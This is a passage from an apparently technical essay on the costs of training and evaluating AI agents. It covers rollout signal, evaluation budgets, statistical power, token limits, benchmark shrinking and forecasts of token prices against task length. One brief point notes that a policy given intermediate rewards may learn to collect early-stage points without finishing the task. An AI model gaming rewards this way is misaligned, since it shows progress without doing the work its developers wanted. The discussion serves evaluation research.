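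NVIDIA used PivotRL to train Nemotron 3 Super on programming, search, command-line work and conversational tool use. It still ran full episodes for software engineering, but in a separate stage because those slow rollouts would have held up the shorter tasks.

### Feedback at the point of error

Cursor kept full episodes for Composer 2.5 but added a training signal at the turns where something went wrong. When the model calls an unavailable tool, for example, the training software inserts a short reminder listing the available tools just before that turn. With the reminder, the model gives the wrong call a lower probability and a valid call a higher one. The software then trains the model, without the reminder, to match those probabilities for that turn only. The ordinary reward for the whole episode still applies.

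This method needs no new rollouts. It adds one more pass of the model over the same text, which takes about a third of the arithmetic of a training pass. Somebody also has to identify the mistakes and write the reminders, so the method suits specific habits that a developer can describe. Cursor used it for coding style, communication and tool errors, but doesn't report how much it improved the model or reduced the number of rollouts.

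Finding the right turn may matter more than the wording of the reminder. *PIVOT* (2026), which studies this kind of training in agents that work with images, attributes most of the benefit to going back to the exact step where the episode became unrecoverable, and much less to additional hints.

### Rewards along the way

A developer can also score progress before the end of an episode. In the earlier example, where each turn has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake, a single final score gives no signal for 87% of groups of eight 400-turn attempts. If a program instead awards a point for every 50 turns' worth of work completed, a group gives no signal only when all eight attempts stop at the same stage, which happens in fewer than one in a thousand groups. The policy also learns roughly where each attempt failed.

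The hard part is finding stages that a program can check. If a judge has to assess each step instead, scoring can take a lot of compute. In the search-agent run described earlier, it raised GPU-hours by 66%. The policy may also learn to collect points for the early stages without finishing the task, so most of the reward still needs to depend on the final result.

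## Budgeting an evaluation of AI agents

An evaluation multiplies the cost of one episode by the number of tasks, the number of runs at each task and the number of agents. An agent here means a model together with its scaffold, the software that writes its prompts, gives it tools and decides when it stops. If A agents attempt n tasks r times each, the bill is

$$\text{total} = A\,n\,r\,(c_{\text{run}} + c_{\text{judge}}) + D$$

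where c_run is the average cost of an episode, including its sandbox, and c_judge is the cost of scoring it, which is close to zero when a program can check the result. D covers pilot runs, crashes and results that the researchers have to throw away. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, finished a set of runs on a customer-service benchmark before they found that the scaffold's prompt contained examples from the test itself, so they had to discard that scaffold's results.

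### What published evaluations cost

Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 rollouts, or $1.84 each, to test nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. One pass through the cheapest benchmark averaged $13, while one pass through Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 web tasks, averaged more than $450. The team skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000. They ran nearly every combination of model and scaffold only once, so the results give very little information about noise.

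The choice of scaffold can affect the cost of an evaluation more than the choice of model. The leaderboard's results page for an OpenAI model, *o3 Medium (April 2025)*, lists two runs on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 questions that need web browsing and other tools. With a scaffold built for research questions, o3 cost $136.39 and answered 32.7% of the questions. With a general-purpose scaffold, it cost $2,828.54, about 21 times as much, and answered 28.5%. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) points out that the higher figure is the cost before any discount for cached input, so a run that uses caching might cost much less. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a similar result from Exgentic, a $22,000 sweep of agent configurations in which costs on identical tasks differed by a factor of 33.

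In PaperBench, an agent tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Hugging Face puts the model fees at about $400 per paper with OpenAI's o1, or $8,000 for one pass through all 20. A judge model then grades each submission against a long rubric. According to *PaperBench* (2025), grading costs about $66 per paper with o3-mini, which adds $1,320. Hugging Face puts the whole evaluation at about $9,500. GPT-4o-mini would grade a paper for $8, but it scored 0.59 on a test of judges where o3-mini scored 0.83 and a perfect score is 1. Grading with o1 would cost about $830 per paper, about twice as much as the attempt.

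Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports on 68 unsolved mathematical problems that an agent must prove or disprove in Lean. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none. Every unsuccessful attempt used up its budget, so evaluating a model on a benchmark this hard costs close to the number of tasks times the dollar limit, or roughly $20,000 here.

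In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom explain that their software undercounted Astra's spending. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software used an older model's prices, which were about half as high. Attempts that appeared to reach $300 had actually cost $545 to $572, which brings the cost of the run to about $37,000. Adamczewski and Bloom later corrected the score by dropping one solution that had cost $405.

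| Evaluation | What the bill covers | Bill | Per attempt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine benchmarks | Nine models, nearly all run once | About $40,000 | $1.84 | Kapoor and colleagues |
| GAIA, o3, general scaffold | 165 questions, one run | $2,829 | $17 | *o3 Medium (April 2025)* |
| GAIA, o3, research scaffold | 165 questions, one run | $136 | $0.83 | *o3 Medium (April 2025)* |
| PaperBench, o1 | 20 papers, one run, with judge | About $9,500 | $475 | Hugging Face |
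| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra | 68 problems, one run | About $20,000 planned, $37,000 at real prices | $300 planned, $540 at real prices | Adamczewski and Bloom |

### How many runs a comparison takes

Suppose one agent passes 50% of the tasks of some kind and another passes 55%. A researcher wants at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference where there is none (95% confidence) and an 80% chance of detecting this one (80% power). If every run is independent, the number of runs each agent needs is

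$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 7.84\times\frac{0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}570$$

At $2 a run, close to the average that Kapoor and colleagues paid, 1,570 runs per agent cost about $3,140, or $6,280 for two agents. At $100 a run, the same runs cost $157,000 per agent, or $314,000 for two. Detecting a gap of 2.5 points instead of 5 quadruples these totals.

Giving both agents the same tasks reduces the number. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing the difference between two models question by question instead of comparing their overall scores. Tasks that both agents pass, or both fail, say nothing about which is better, and in a paired comparison they drop out of the noise as well. If the agents get different results on a share w of the tasks, and their true pass rates differ by d, the number of tasks needed is

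$$n = 7.84\;\frac{w-d^2}{d^2}$$

| Tasks on which the agents differ | Tasks needed for a 5-point gap | Both agents at $2 a run | Both agents at $100 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1,250 | $5,000 | $250,000 |
| 20% | 620 | $2,500 | $124,000 |
| 10% | 310 | $1,200 | $61,000 |

If the two agents' results were unrelated, the results would differ on about half the tasks and pairing would save nothing. Pairing saves the most when the agents are similar, for example two versions of one model.

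Few agent benchmarks have even 310 tasks. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) calculates what gaps between agents small benchmarks can detect. If two equally good agents get different results on m tasks, the probability that all the differences favour the same agent is 2 × (1/2)^m, which first drops below 5% at m = 6. With one run per task, an observed gap of fewer than six tasks therefore can't be significant at the 5% level. On 48 coding tasks, six tasks are 12.5 points, and since real agents each solve some tasks that the other fails, the true gap has to be about 20.7 points for 80% power. The formula above gives the same answer if the agents differ on about 30% of tasks. On the 33 tasks of AssistantBench, the smallest observed gap that can be significant is 18.2 points, which is more than the gap between the best and worst agents tested.

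Leaderboard positions can therefore mean very little. The top two entries on the *GAIA Benchmark* leaderboard answered 107 and 106 questions correctly (64.85% and 64.24%), in one run each. The first run cost $666 and the second $122.

Repeating each task helps, but only up to a point. The standard error of the measured gap is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{task}} + \frac{V_{\text{run}}}{r}\right)}$$

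V_run is the variance that comes from chance between runs of the same task, added up over the two agents. V_task is how much the true gap varies from task to task, and no amount of repetition reduces it. The table assumes 100 tasks, V_run = 0.20 and V_task = 0.05:

| Runs per task | Runs for both agents | Detectable gap on tasks of this kind | Detectable gap on these 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
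| 1 | 200 | 14 points | 12.5 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 8.4 points | 5.6 points |
| 20 | 4,000 | 6.9 points | 2.8 points |

The last column is for a researcher who only wants to know which agent does better on this benchmark, so V_task doesn't matter. Papers often report this easier comparison but draw conclusions that extend beyond the benchmark. Going from one run to five is usually worthwhile, since *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that chance in the model's answers typically adds more noise than the choice of questions does. Public benchmarks use similar numbers. According to *DeltaSelect* (2026), the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard requires at least five runs per task, and DeepSWE, a benchmark of long coding tasks, uses four.

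*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured the noise on 500 software tasks, with ten runs of each configuration. The typical standard deviation between full runs was 1.5 points. Detecting a 2-point improvement took about 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement took 36. Nine runs of 500 tasks make 4,500 episodes, which would cost about $14,700 per agent at $3.26 each. That price is the median per task that Ndzomga found for a 50-task version of the same benchmark. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the spread between single runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points over 60,000 episodes, wide enough to mislead people.

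Comparing methods of improving agents costs even more, because each run of a method produces a different agent. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) estimates that on Terminal-Bench, each automatic improvement method would need 23 independent runs to establish a 3.4-point advantage, the median margin in nine published papers. A quarter of the margins were 1.2 points or less, and establishing a 1.2-point advantage would take 181 runs per method. Comparisons of reinforcement learning methods should have the same problem, since two training runs with identical settings also produce different policies.

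### What a token limit hides

Every agent evaluation needs some limit, because an agent that can't solve a task may keep trying indefinitely. If successful attempts cost c_s on average and failures run to the limit L, the average cost of an attempt is

$$c_{\text{run}} = p\,c_s + (1-p)\,L$$

If half of all attempts succeed at $10 each and the rest fail after spending the full limit, raising the limit from $50 to $500 raises the average cost per attempt from $30 to $255, even if no more attempts succeed. Evaluators may therefore be tempted to set a low limit.

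In *More compute, more capability* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how a low token limit affects results. It ran frontier models with budgets from low to very high on its own cybersecurity tasks and on public benchmarks of software engineering, academic questions and health. Increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens per task raised performance by about 25% on two software benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, performance rose by about 22% with budgets of up to 5 million. The models could not solve about 8% of the cybersecurity tasks with fewer than 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million.

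AISI's explanation is that longer tasks need more tokens. For 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, the researchers compared the fewest tokens any model used in a successful attempt with the time a skilled person would need. Token use grew in proportion to human time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour and billions on one that takes a week. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are scored as failures of ability. One simulated attack on a computer network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

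The token limit has a large effect on measured time horizons. On the cybersecurity tasks, the best current models had an 80% time horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the measured trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. An evaluation with a low token limit could therefore understate both how capable current models are and how fast models are improving.

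More tokens don't always help. On HealthBench, where agents can't easily check their own answers, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI found the largest gains in areas like code and maths, where agents can check their answers more easily. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), more spending raised scores on a benchmark of attacking computer systems, but the best result on a defensive benchmark came from a model that spent less than some of the others.

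At the Sonnet prices used earlier, an attempt that fails at 2.5 million tokens costs about $1.40, and one that fails at 50 million costs about $18, assuming that the history grows steadily and most tokens are read from the cache, as in the earlier example. Raising the token limit twentyfold therefore multiplies the cost of a failed attempt by about 13.

Researchers can get scores for every token limit from one set of runs at the highest limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) records how many tokens each attempt had used when it first reached its final score. The score at any lower limit is then the share of attempts that had succeeded by that point. Comparisons between limits are paired because they use the same attempts. The method is less reliable if the agent can see its remaining budget, because it may then pace itself. Astra's budget tool showed about $140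 left when Astra had spent its full $300, and Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that Astra might have worked differently with the correct figure.

An evaluation's result also depends on whether the budget goes to one long attempt or several short ones. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that agents kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but that extending an attempt eventually helped less than starting a new one. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do would have to try both.

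Two token limits with the same number can allow very different amounts of work, depending on how they count tokens. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) gives models one million output tokens per attempt and doesn't mention a limit on input. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) sets a limit of 5 million tokens, but counts output tokens double and cached input at a tenth. In the earlier example, where each turn adds 1,000 tokens, an agent would reach a plain limit of 5 million after about 100 turns and this weighted one after about 300. A weighted count is closer to the real cost, although at Sonnet's prices output should count five times as much as uncached input.

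### Why agent benchmarks shrink so little

Researchers can run ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks with far fewer questions. According to Hugging Face, one team reduced the compute for HELM, a large suite of language-model tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 and got nearly the same ranking of models. Another replaced the 14,000 questions of MMLU, a general knowledge test, with 100 and estimated scores to within about 2%. This works because a small subset of the thousands of questions in these benchmarks accounts for most of the differences between models.

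Agent benchmarks start out small, and one with 50 tasks can't be cut a hundredfold. Tasks are also poor substitutes for one another. Ndzomga compared eight agent benchmarks and found average correlations between task results of only 0.03 to 0.30. A subset of tasks that ranks agents correctly with one scaffold may not do so with another.

He recommends keeping only tasks that earlier agents passed in 30–70% of attempts. The information a task gives about an agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, so it is greatest at 50% and zero for tasks that every agent passes or fails. The rule also suits the paired comparison, in which tasks with the same result for both agents contribute nothing. It removed 44–70% of the tasks, which makes an evaluation 1.8 to 3.3 times cheaper if cost is proportional to the number of tasks. Hugging Face rounds this to 2 to 3.5 times. The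 median saving was $95 per agent on the 50-task coding benchmark and $189 on Online Mind2Web.

The shorter benchmarks preserved rankings better than scores. Their average rank correlation with the full benchmark was 0.94, and the worst was 0.87. When Ndzomga tested on scaffolds that hadn't been used to choose the tasks, even the best selection methods explained only 65% of the variation in scores on average, though they ordered about 90% of pairs correctly. The rule fails when a benchmark has few tasks of medium difficulty, as with SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark that had only four such tasks. It also needs full results from at least five to ten agents first, and from about fifteen for stable results.

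The rule has a serious drawback for measuring the limits of a model's ability, because it drops the hardest tasks first, and AISI found that models solved those tasks only at high token limits. A shortened benchmark can show which of two coding agents to buy, but it would be unsuitable for finding out whether a new model can do something that no earlier model could.

Benchmarks made of open problems also shrink as the problems get solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of its 68 Erdős problems as solved by 29 October 2026. Later models may have seen the solutions in training, in which case Epoch could compare models only on the remaining problems.

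### Testing a model while it trains

Developers also evaluate unfinished models, so one training run can involve dozens of evaluations. Hugging Face cites Pythia, a family of 16 open models released with 154 saved versions each, or 2,464 in total. Perlitz and colleagues, who shortened HELM, noted that testing all the saved versions could cost more than pretraining the models. That is most likely for small models, which are cheap to train.

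Nobody seems to have published the equivalent figure for agents in reinforcement learning, but it can be estimated. If each evaluation takes V rollouts and runs every k updates, and each update uses B training rollouts, evaluation increases the number of rollouts by a fraction V/(kB). Five trials on each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 take 445 rollouts. Running them every 50 updates adds 14% if an update uses 64 rollouts, as in RadixArk's run, and less than 2% if it uses 512. With 64 rollouts per update, an evaluation of 1,570 rollouts would add 49%. Evaluation episodes can also use more compute than training episodes, because a developer may allow them more turns.

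Frequent small evaluations can also overstate the best version's score. If 20 saved versions are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will be nearly 4 points too high on average. A developer who picks a version this way should test it again with new runs before reporting a score. It is cheaper to use a small, shortened benchmark during training, where only the trend matters, and run the full one only on a few finalists.

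### Who can afford to check

A university group can afford one pass through most of these benchmarks, but repeated runs cost much more. Hugging Face estimates that eight runs of everything in the $40,000 leaderboard would cost about $320,000, and eight runs of PaperBench for a single agent more than $75,000. OpenAI made a cheaper version of PaperBench that grades the code without running it, because many groups couldn't afford the full one.

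Reasoning models had already raised the cost of ordinary benchmarks. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, spent $2,767 to run seven benchmarks on OpenAI's o1 and $109 to run them on the older GPT-4o, according to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI. The o1 model wrote eight times as many tokens, and each token cost more.

In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Epoch AI researcher Cottier (2025) guessed that thorough and timely evaluation of frontier models would cost on the order of millions of dollars a year. The cost of reaching a given score has dropped by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, so an evaluator could spend less by waiting. But by then the ability being tested would be cheap for everyone else too, and the evaluation would come too late to help anyone prepare.

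Outside evaluators therefore tend to run each test once, set low limits or accept help from the companies whose models they test. Kapoor and colleagues thank OpenAI for the credits they used to evaluate its models. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* team has paused adding new models to concentrate on measuring reliability, according to its home page. Credits don't make the results wrong, but a company can withdraw them, and a group that depends on them can't easily choose what to test.

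Sharing complete records would make evaluation results cheaper to check. Kapoor and colleagues published the logs of all their rollouts, so other researchers can rescore them or look for cheating without paying to run them again. In some areas, checking a success costs almost nothing. For example, anyone can verify one of Astra's Lean proofs on an ordinary computer, however expensive the proof was to find.

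A claim that a model can't do something, such as a developer's claim that its model is too weak to be dangerous, is much harder to check. A log of failed attempts shows only that those attempts failed with that scaffold and that limit. To test the claim, an independent evaluator has to spend at least as much as the developer did, and probably more, since AISI's results show a higher limit can turn failures into successes.

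## Forecasting whether cheaper tokens will outrun longer tasks

Whether an experiment will cost more next year than this year depends on three quantities. If it runs E episodes of K tokens each, and a token costs p on average, the bill is

$$C = E \times K \times p$$

Longer tasks raise K, and price cuts lower p. E can stay the same, because the number of runs needed to tell two agents apart depends on their pass rates, not on task length.

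### How far prices have to fall

Let the length of a task be the time a skilled person would need for it, and suppose this length doubles every d months. If tokens per episode grow in proportion to task length raised to a power a, the price per token has to fall each year by a factor of

$$2^{12a/d}$$

to keep the bill constant. When tokens grow in proportion to length (a = 1), the price has to fall eightfold a year if length doubles every four months, and about 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven.

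AISI's comparison of successful attempts gave a power between about 0.7 and 1. The earlier example of a cached episode growing from 200 turns to 400 implies a power of about 1.8 for an agent that rereads its whole history. The table shows how much prices must fall each year to break even.

| Task length doubles every | Power 0.7 | Power 1 | Power 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.3× | 3.3× | 8.5× |
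| 4 months | 4.3× | 8× | 42× |
| 89 days | 7.3× | 17× | 170× |

The way an agent manages its context therefore matters at least as much as the speed at which tasks get longer.

### How fast tasks are getting longer

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, estimates how long skilled people need for a set of software tasks and then runs models on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR estimated this horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025.

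In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days since 2019. A fix in March 2026 lowered METR's time horizons for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon, and in June Anthropic estimated roughly four months.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A forecast for late 2026 therefore has to extend a trend that METR can no longer measure well.

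Other evidence about recent growth is mixed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. He reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its internal tasks grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extensions of METR's chart predict. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises a METR report on how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. If time horizons sped up by the same factor, a doubling time of four months would become two, and task length would grow 64-fold a year. That conversion is a guess, because METR's comparison uses a general index of ability, not task length.

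Four and seven months are reasonable values for planning. A researcher who trains or tests on real company work might use seven, and one whose tasks resemble METR's might use four.

### Ord's hourly costs

Tokens per task have grown faster than task length over the long run, according to Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025). He estimates that over seven years, tokens generated per task grew about 100,000-fold, or 5.2-fold a year, and model size grew 4,000-fold, or 3.3-fold a year. METR's doubling time of 196 days implies that task length grew 3.6-fold a year, so tokens grew roughly as task length to the power 1.3.

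Ord calculates an agent's cost per hour of the human work it replaces by dividing the cost of a task at the model's 50% time horizon by the length of that horizon. If this hourly cost stays constant, agents remain equally competitive with people as tasks get longer. If it rises, the horizon trend partly reflects higher spending.

Ord first asked METR for the cost of its runs. METR explained that it keeps spending until a model's performance stops improving, and sometimes far past that point, so total spending is a poor guide to the cost of reaching that performance. He instead used a chart on METR's page about GPT-5 that plots the horizon each agent reaches against the cost per task. Both axes are logarithmic, so every line of constant hourly cost has a slope of 1.

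For each agent, Ord found the cheapest such line that touches its curve, and called the point of contact the sweet spot. Up to that point, each 1% of extra spending lengthens the horizon by at least 1%. He also marked a saturation point, where 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. The table combines his hourly figures with his task lengths.

| Agent | Point on its curve | Cost per hour of human work | Cost of one task |
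|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 | |
| Grok 4 | Start of its final plateau | $13 | |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 | About $10 |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour tasks | $120 | $240 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 | |
| o3 | 1.5-hour tasks, its full horizon | $350 | $525 |
| Human software engineer | Any length | About $120 | |

GPT-5's tasks became 2.7 times longer and about 25 times more expensive. Among the agents Ord plotted, those with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour, at both the sweet spots and the saturation points.

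He lists several weaknesses. The chart covers few models, and METR's costs for the OpenAI models were estimates based on o1, so the costs in those curves might be several times too high. Some agents hold back their answers until the last moment, which makes their curves jump at the end. He also didn't plot hourly cost against release date or fit a trend line. He calls the evidence moderate in the essay, but in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026) he describes his result as "weak evidence of a noisy trend".

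His method can also overstate the cost of a typical task. Suppose an agent with a $5 limit per task completes most one-hour tasks. With a $50 limit, it also completes some six-hour tasks, which raises its measured horizon to two hours. Dividing $50 by two hours gives $25 an hour, but the six-hour tasks cost only about $8 an hour and the one-hour tasks at most $5.

The overstatement is smaller for experiments, because failed attempts often use up the whole limit and the experimenter pays for them. If a successful two-hour attempt costs $10 and half of all attempts fail after spending $50, the average attempt costs $30, or $15 an hour. Ord's figures are therefore best read as upper estimates of what experimenters pay, with a wide margin for the OpenAI models.

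### The same ability keeps getting cheaper

In a February 2026 reply to Ord, Epoch AI questioned his figures on the scaling of reinforcement learning and objected that every model in his analysis was among the best available when it came out. His comparison therefore can't show how quickly an ability gets cheaper after it first appears. Epoch AI put that rate at very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year.

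In its example, reaching about 27% on the FrontierMath benchmark took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting in December 2025. The cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Since the number of tokens fell 8.6-fold, the price per token must have nearly tripled. The whole saving came from using fewer tokens, and a forecast based only on the price per token would have wrongly implied that the task was getting more expensive.

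Epoch AI acknowledges that the fall in cost may slow. A model may need a minimum size to work well as an agent, and small models trained to imitate large ones seem more brittle and may do better on benchmarks than in real use. Epoch AI also agrees with Ord that new, harder tasks often need more steps and so are expensive at first.

Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI later made a fuller estimate in *The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026). According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news report, they took five benchmarks covering maths, science and games and tracked the cheapest model that could reach each score, counting the tokens it used. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of reaching one score fell from $0.30 a question with o3 to $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna in under 18 months. That 725-fold drop is far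 larger than the overall rate would give, which is about 47-fold over 18 months.

The cost of an AI ability falls fastest when the ability is new. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that costs dropped about 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later. At those rates, a newly reached ability would cost about a third as much after three months, and the yearly fall would eventually slow to less than fivefold. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that the headline comparison with other technologies uses the cost of answering a multiple-choice question. The cost of running an agent for hours may follow a different trend.

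OpenAI's price cuts on 30 July 2026 affected the two groups of buyers differently. OpenAI lowered the prices of its smaller models, Terra and Luna, but not of its top model, Sol, so researchers who needed Sol saved nothing. Luna's price fell to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* reports that Luna at its highest setting matched the index score of GPT-5.4, a flagship model launched in March at $2.50 and $15. The same score had become about 13 times cheaper per token in roughly four months, although a model at its highest setting may use more tokens.

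### Both trends in one dataset

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured both trends with the same data, from April 2024 to November 2025. They calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest price any provider charged. They then estimated how quickly the cost of a given score fell among models that no earlier model beat on both price and score.

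| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost for the same score | 90% interval | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× | 2.4–11.5× | 53 |
| AIME-style maths | 11.7× | 5.3–25.9× | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× | 0.7–32× | 13 |

The interval for SWE-bench Verified, the only agent benchmark of the three, is wide enough to include no progress. With every model included, the declines were smaller on all three benchmarks, and 3.8-fold on GPQA Diamond. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about threefold a year to better algorithms, close to Tadepalli's 2.5.

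Over the same period, the cost of running the best model available rose about 3- to 18-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues explain how both findings can be true. If prices fall tenfold but the next improvement takes 100 times more computation, the best score costs ten times more than before. Their frontier samples have only five to seven models per benchmark, and the period includes the arrival of reasoning models, which write far more tokens. The rise could slow now that this change is over.

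The share of progress due to higher spending varied by benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, progress was about half as fast at constant cost. On the coding and maths benchmarks, frontier scores rose only 12% and 14% faster than cost-adjusted ones. This weakens Ord's suggestion that higher spending drives much of the horizon trend, since METR's tasks resemble the coding benchmark more than the science questions. The coding result rests on 13 data points, though, so it isn't conclusive.

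They also argue that the cost of evaluations probably tracks the cost of reinforcement learning, though they didn't measure training costs.

### Price per token and price per completed task

The break-even calculation depends on the price per token, which *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) studies most directly. It combines 21,024 posted prices with an ability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores, and estimates that the price per token for models of equal ability fell about 40% (1.7-fold) a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The central estimate ranges from 1.4-fold to 2.4-fold, depending on how the paper allows for errors in the scale and whether it drops six benchmarks that may have leaked into training data.

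All of that decline came from better models. The price of an existing model fell only about 7% a year, and the average posted price of the models on sale rose by about 7%. A new model usually costs about as much per token as the ones it surpasses. Someone who always uses the latest model should therefore assume that p stays roughly constant, whereas a four-month doubling time requires p to fall eightfold each year. Half of the index's decline happened in two months of 2025, and the index didn't fall at all from January to July 2026.

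Zhu's estimate of 1.7-fold and Emberson and Roodman's estimate of 13-fold differ partly because Zhu's covers the whole market, while theirs follows the cheapest model. That can't be the main reason, since even in Zhu's data the cheapest token price above a fixed level of ability fell only 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year. Zhu's index also leaves out savings from models that need fewer tokens, which made up the whole saving in the FrontierMath example. The estimates also cover different time periods, and posted prices don't include discounts.

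An index of the price per completed task would account for token savings. Zhu tried to build one, but withdrew the result from the first version of his paper because he couldn't tell from the data whether the price had risen or fallen. One of his three series rises 36% a year, another more than doubles, and the third falls 38%, but all are consistent with no change. His source measured each model's token use only once, in July or August 2026, so he applied those counts to every earlier month. His data also include only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier, too few to test their estimate.

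### Which trend an experiment follows

Ord measured the cost of the best model on tasks near its limit, while Epoch AI measured the cost of an ability that models already had. Epoch AI's trend therefore applies to a researcher who compares two training methods on a fixed set of tasks, because the researcher can use the cheapest model that handles those tasks. Ord's trend applies to a developer who tests the newest model at its limit and can't switch to a cheaper one.

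Reinforcement learning on a frontier model also tends to follow Ord's trend. A group of attempts at a task gives the most signal when about half of them succeed, which is the success rate at the model's 50% time horizon. As the model improves, the most useful training tasks get longer.

The two trends can also be combined. Suppose the cost of an experiment at the frontier rises by a factor f each year, and the cost of any given ability falls by a factor q each year after it first appears. Someone who stays L years behind the frontier then pays less than the frontier price by a factor of

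$$(f q)^{L}$$

With f = 8 and q = 13, a delay of six months cuts the bill tenfold. The delayed bill still grows eightfold a year, though, because it follows the same curve six months later. To keep the bill constant, the researcher has to fall further and further behind. If the frontier horizon doubles every d months, the horizon that a constant budget can buy doubles every

$$d\left(1+\frac{\ln f}{\ln q}\right)$$

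months. The first and third rows of the table pair the ends of Gundlach and colleagues' rounded ranges for the two rates.

| Frontier cost rises yearly by | Cost of a given ability falls yearly by | Horizon doubles at the frontier every | Horizon doubles at constant cost every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 10× | 4 months | 5.9 months |
| 8× | 13× | 4 months | 7.2 months |
| 18× | 5× | 4 months | 11.2 months |

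Even in the worst row, a university group with a constant budget could work on tasks that double in length about once a year. This assumes that agents on long tasks get cheaper as quickly as models answering benchmark questions. There is little evidence for that, as the wide interval for SWE-bench Verified shows.

### Low and high scenarios

The scenarios below start from an experiment that costs $10,000 today. The fixed experiment keeps the same tasks and target score but may switch to a cheaper model. The frontier experiment always uses the newest model, and its tasks get longer as the model's time horizon grows.

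| Experiment | Scenario | Assumptions | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Low | Cost falls 13-fold a year | $770 | $60 |
| Fixed | High | Cost falls 1.7-fold a year | $6,000 | $3,600 |
| Frontier | Low | Length doubles every 7 months, tokens grow as length to the power 0.7, price per token falls 30% a year | $16,000 | $26,000 |
| Frontier | High | Length doubles every 4 months, tokens grow in proportion, price per token stays the same | $80,000 | $640,000 |

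The low fixed scenario is probably too optimistic for the second year, since the decline slows as an ability ages. The high one uses Zhu's price per token and assumes no saving in tokens. A researcher who needs the same model, for instance to replicate a published result, would still pay about $9,300 after a year if its price falls by Zhu's 7%. Gundlach and colleagues found that cheap providers sometimes stop offering old models, so the price can even rise.

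The 30% in the low frontier scenario is Gundlach and colleagues' figure for the yearly fall in hardware costs. The bill could grow faster than in the high scenario. A doubling time of 89 days would make it grow 17-fold a year, close to the fastest rise they measured, and an agent that never summarizes its context could make it grow even faster. Naam's evidence favours the low scenario for developers who work on real company tasks.

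Researchers often respond to a higher price by running fewer episodes. If an episode costs $2 today, $10,000 pays for 5,000 of them. After a year in the high frontier scenario, an episode would cost $16, and $10,000 would pay for 625. That is fewer than the 1,570 independent runs per agent needed to detect a 5-point difference.

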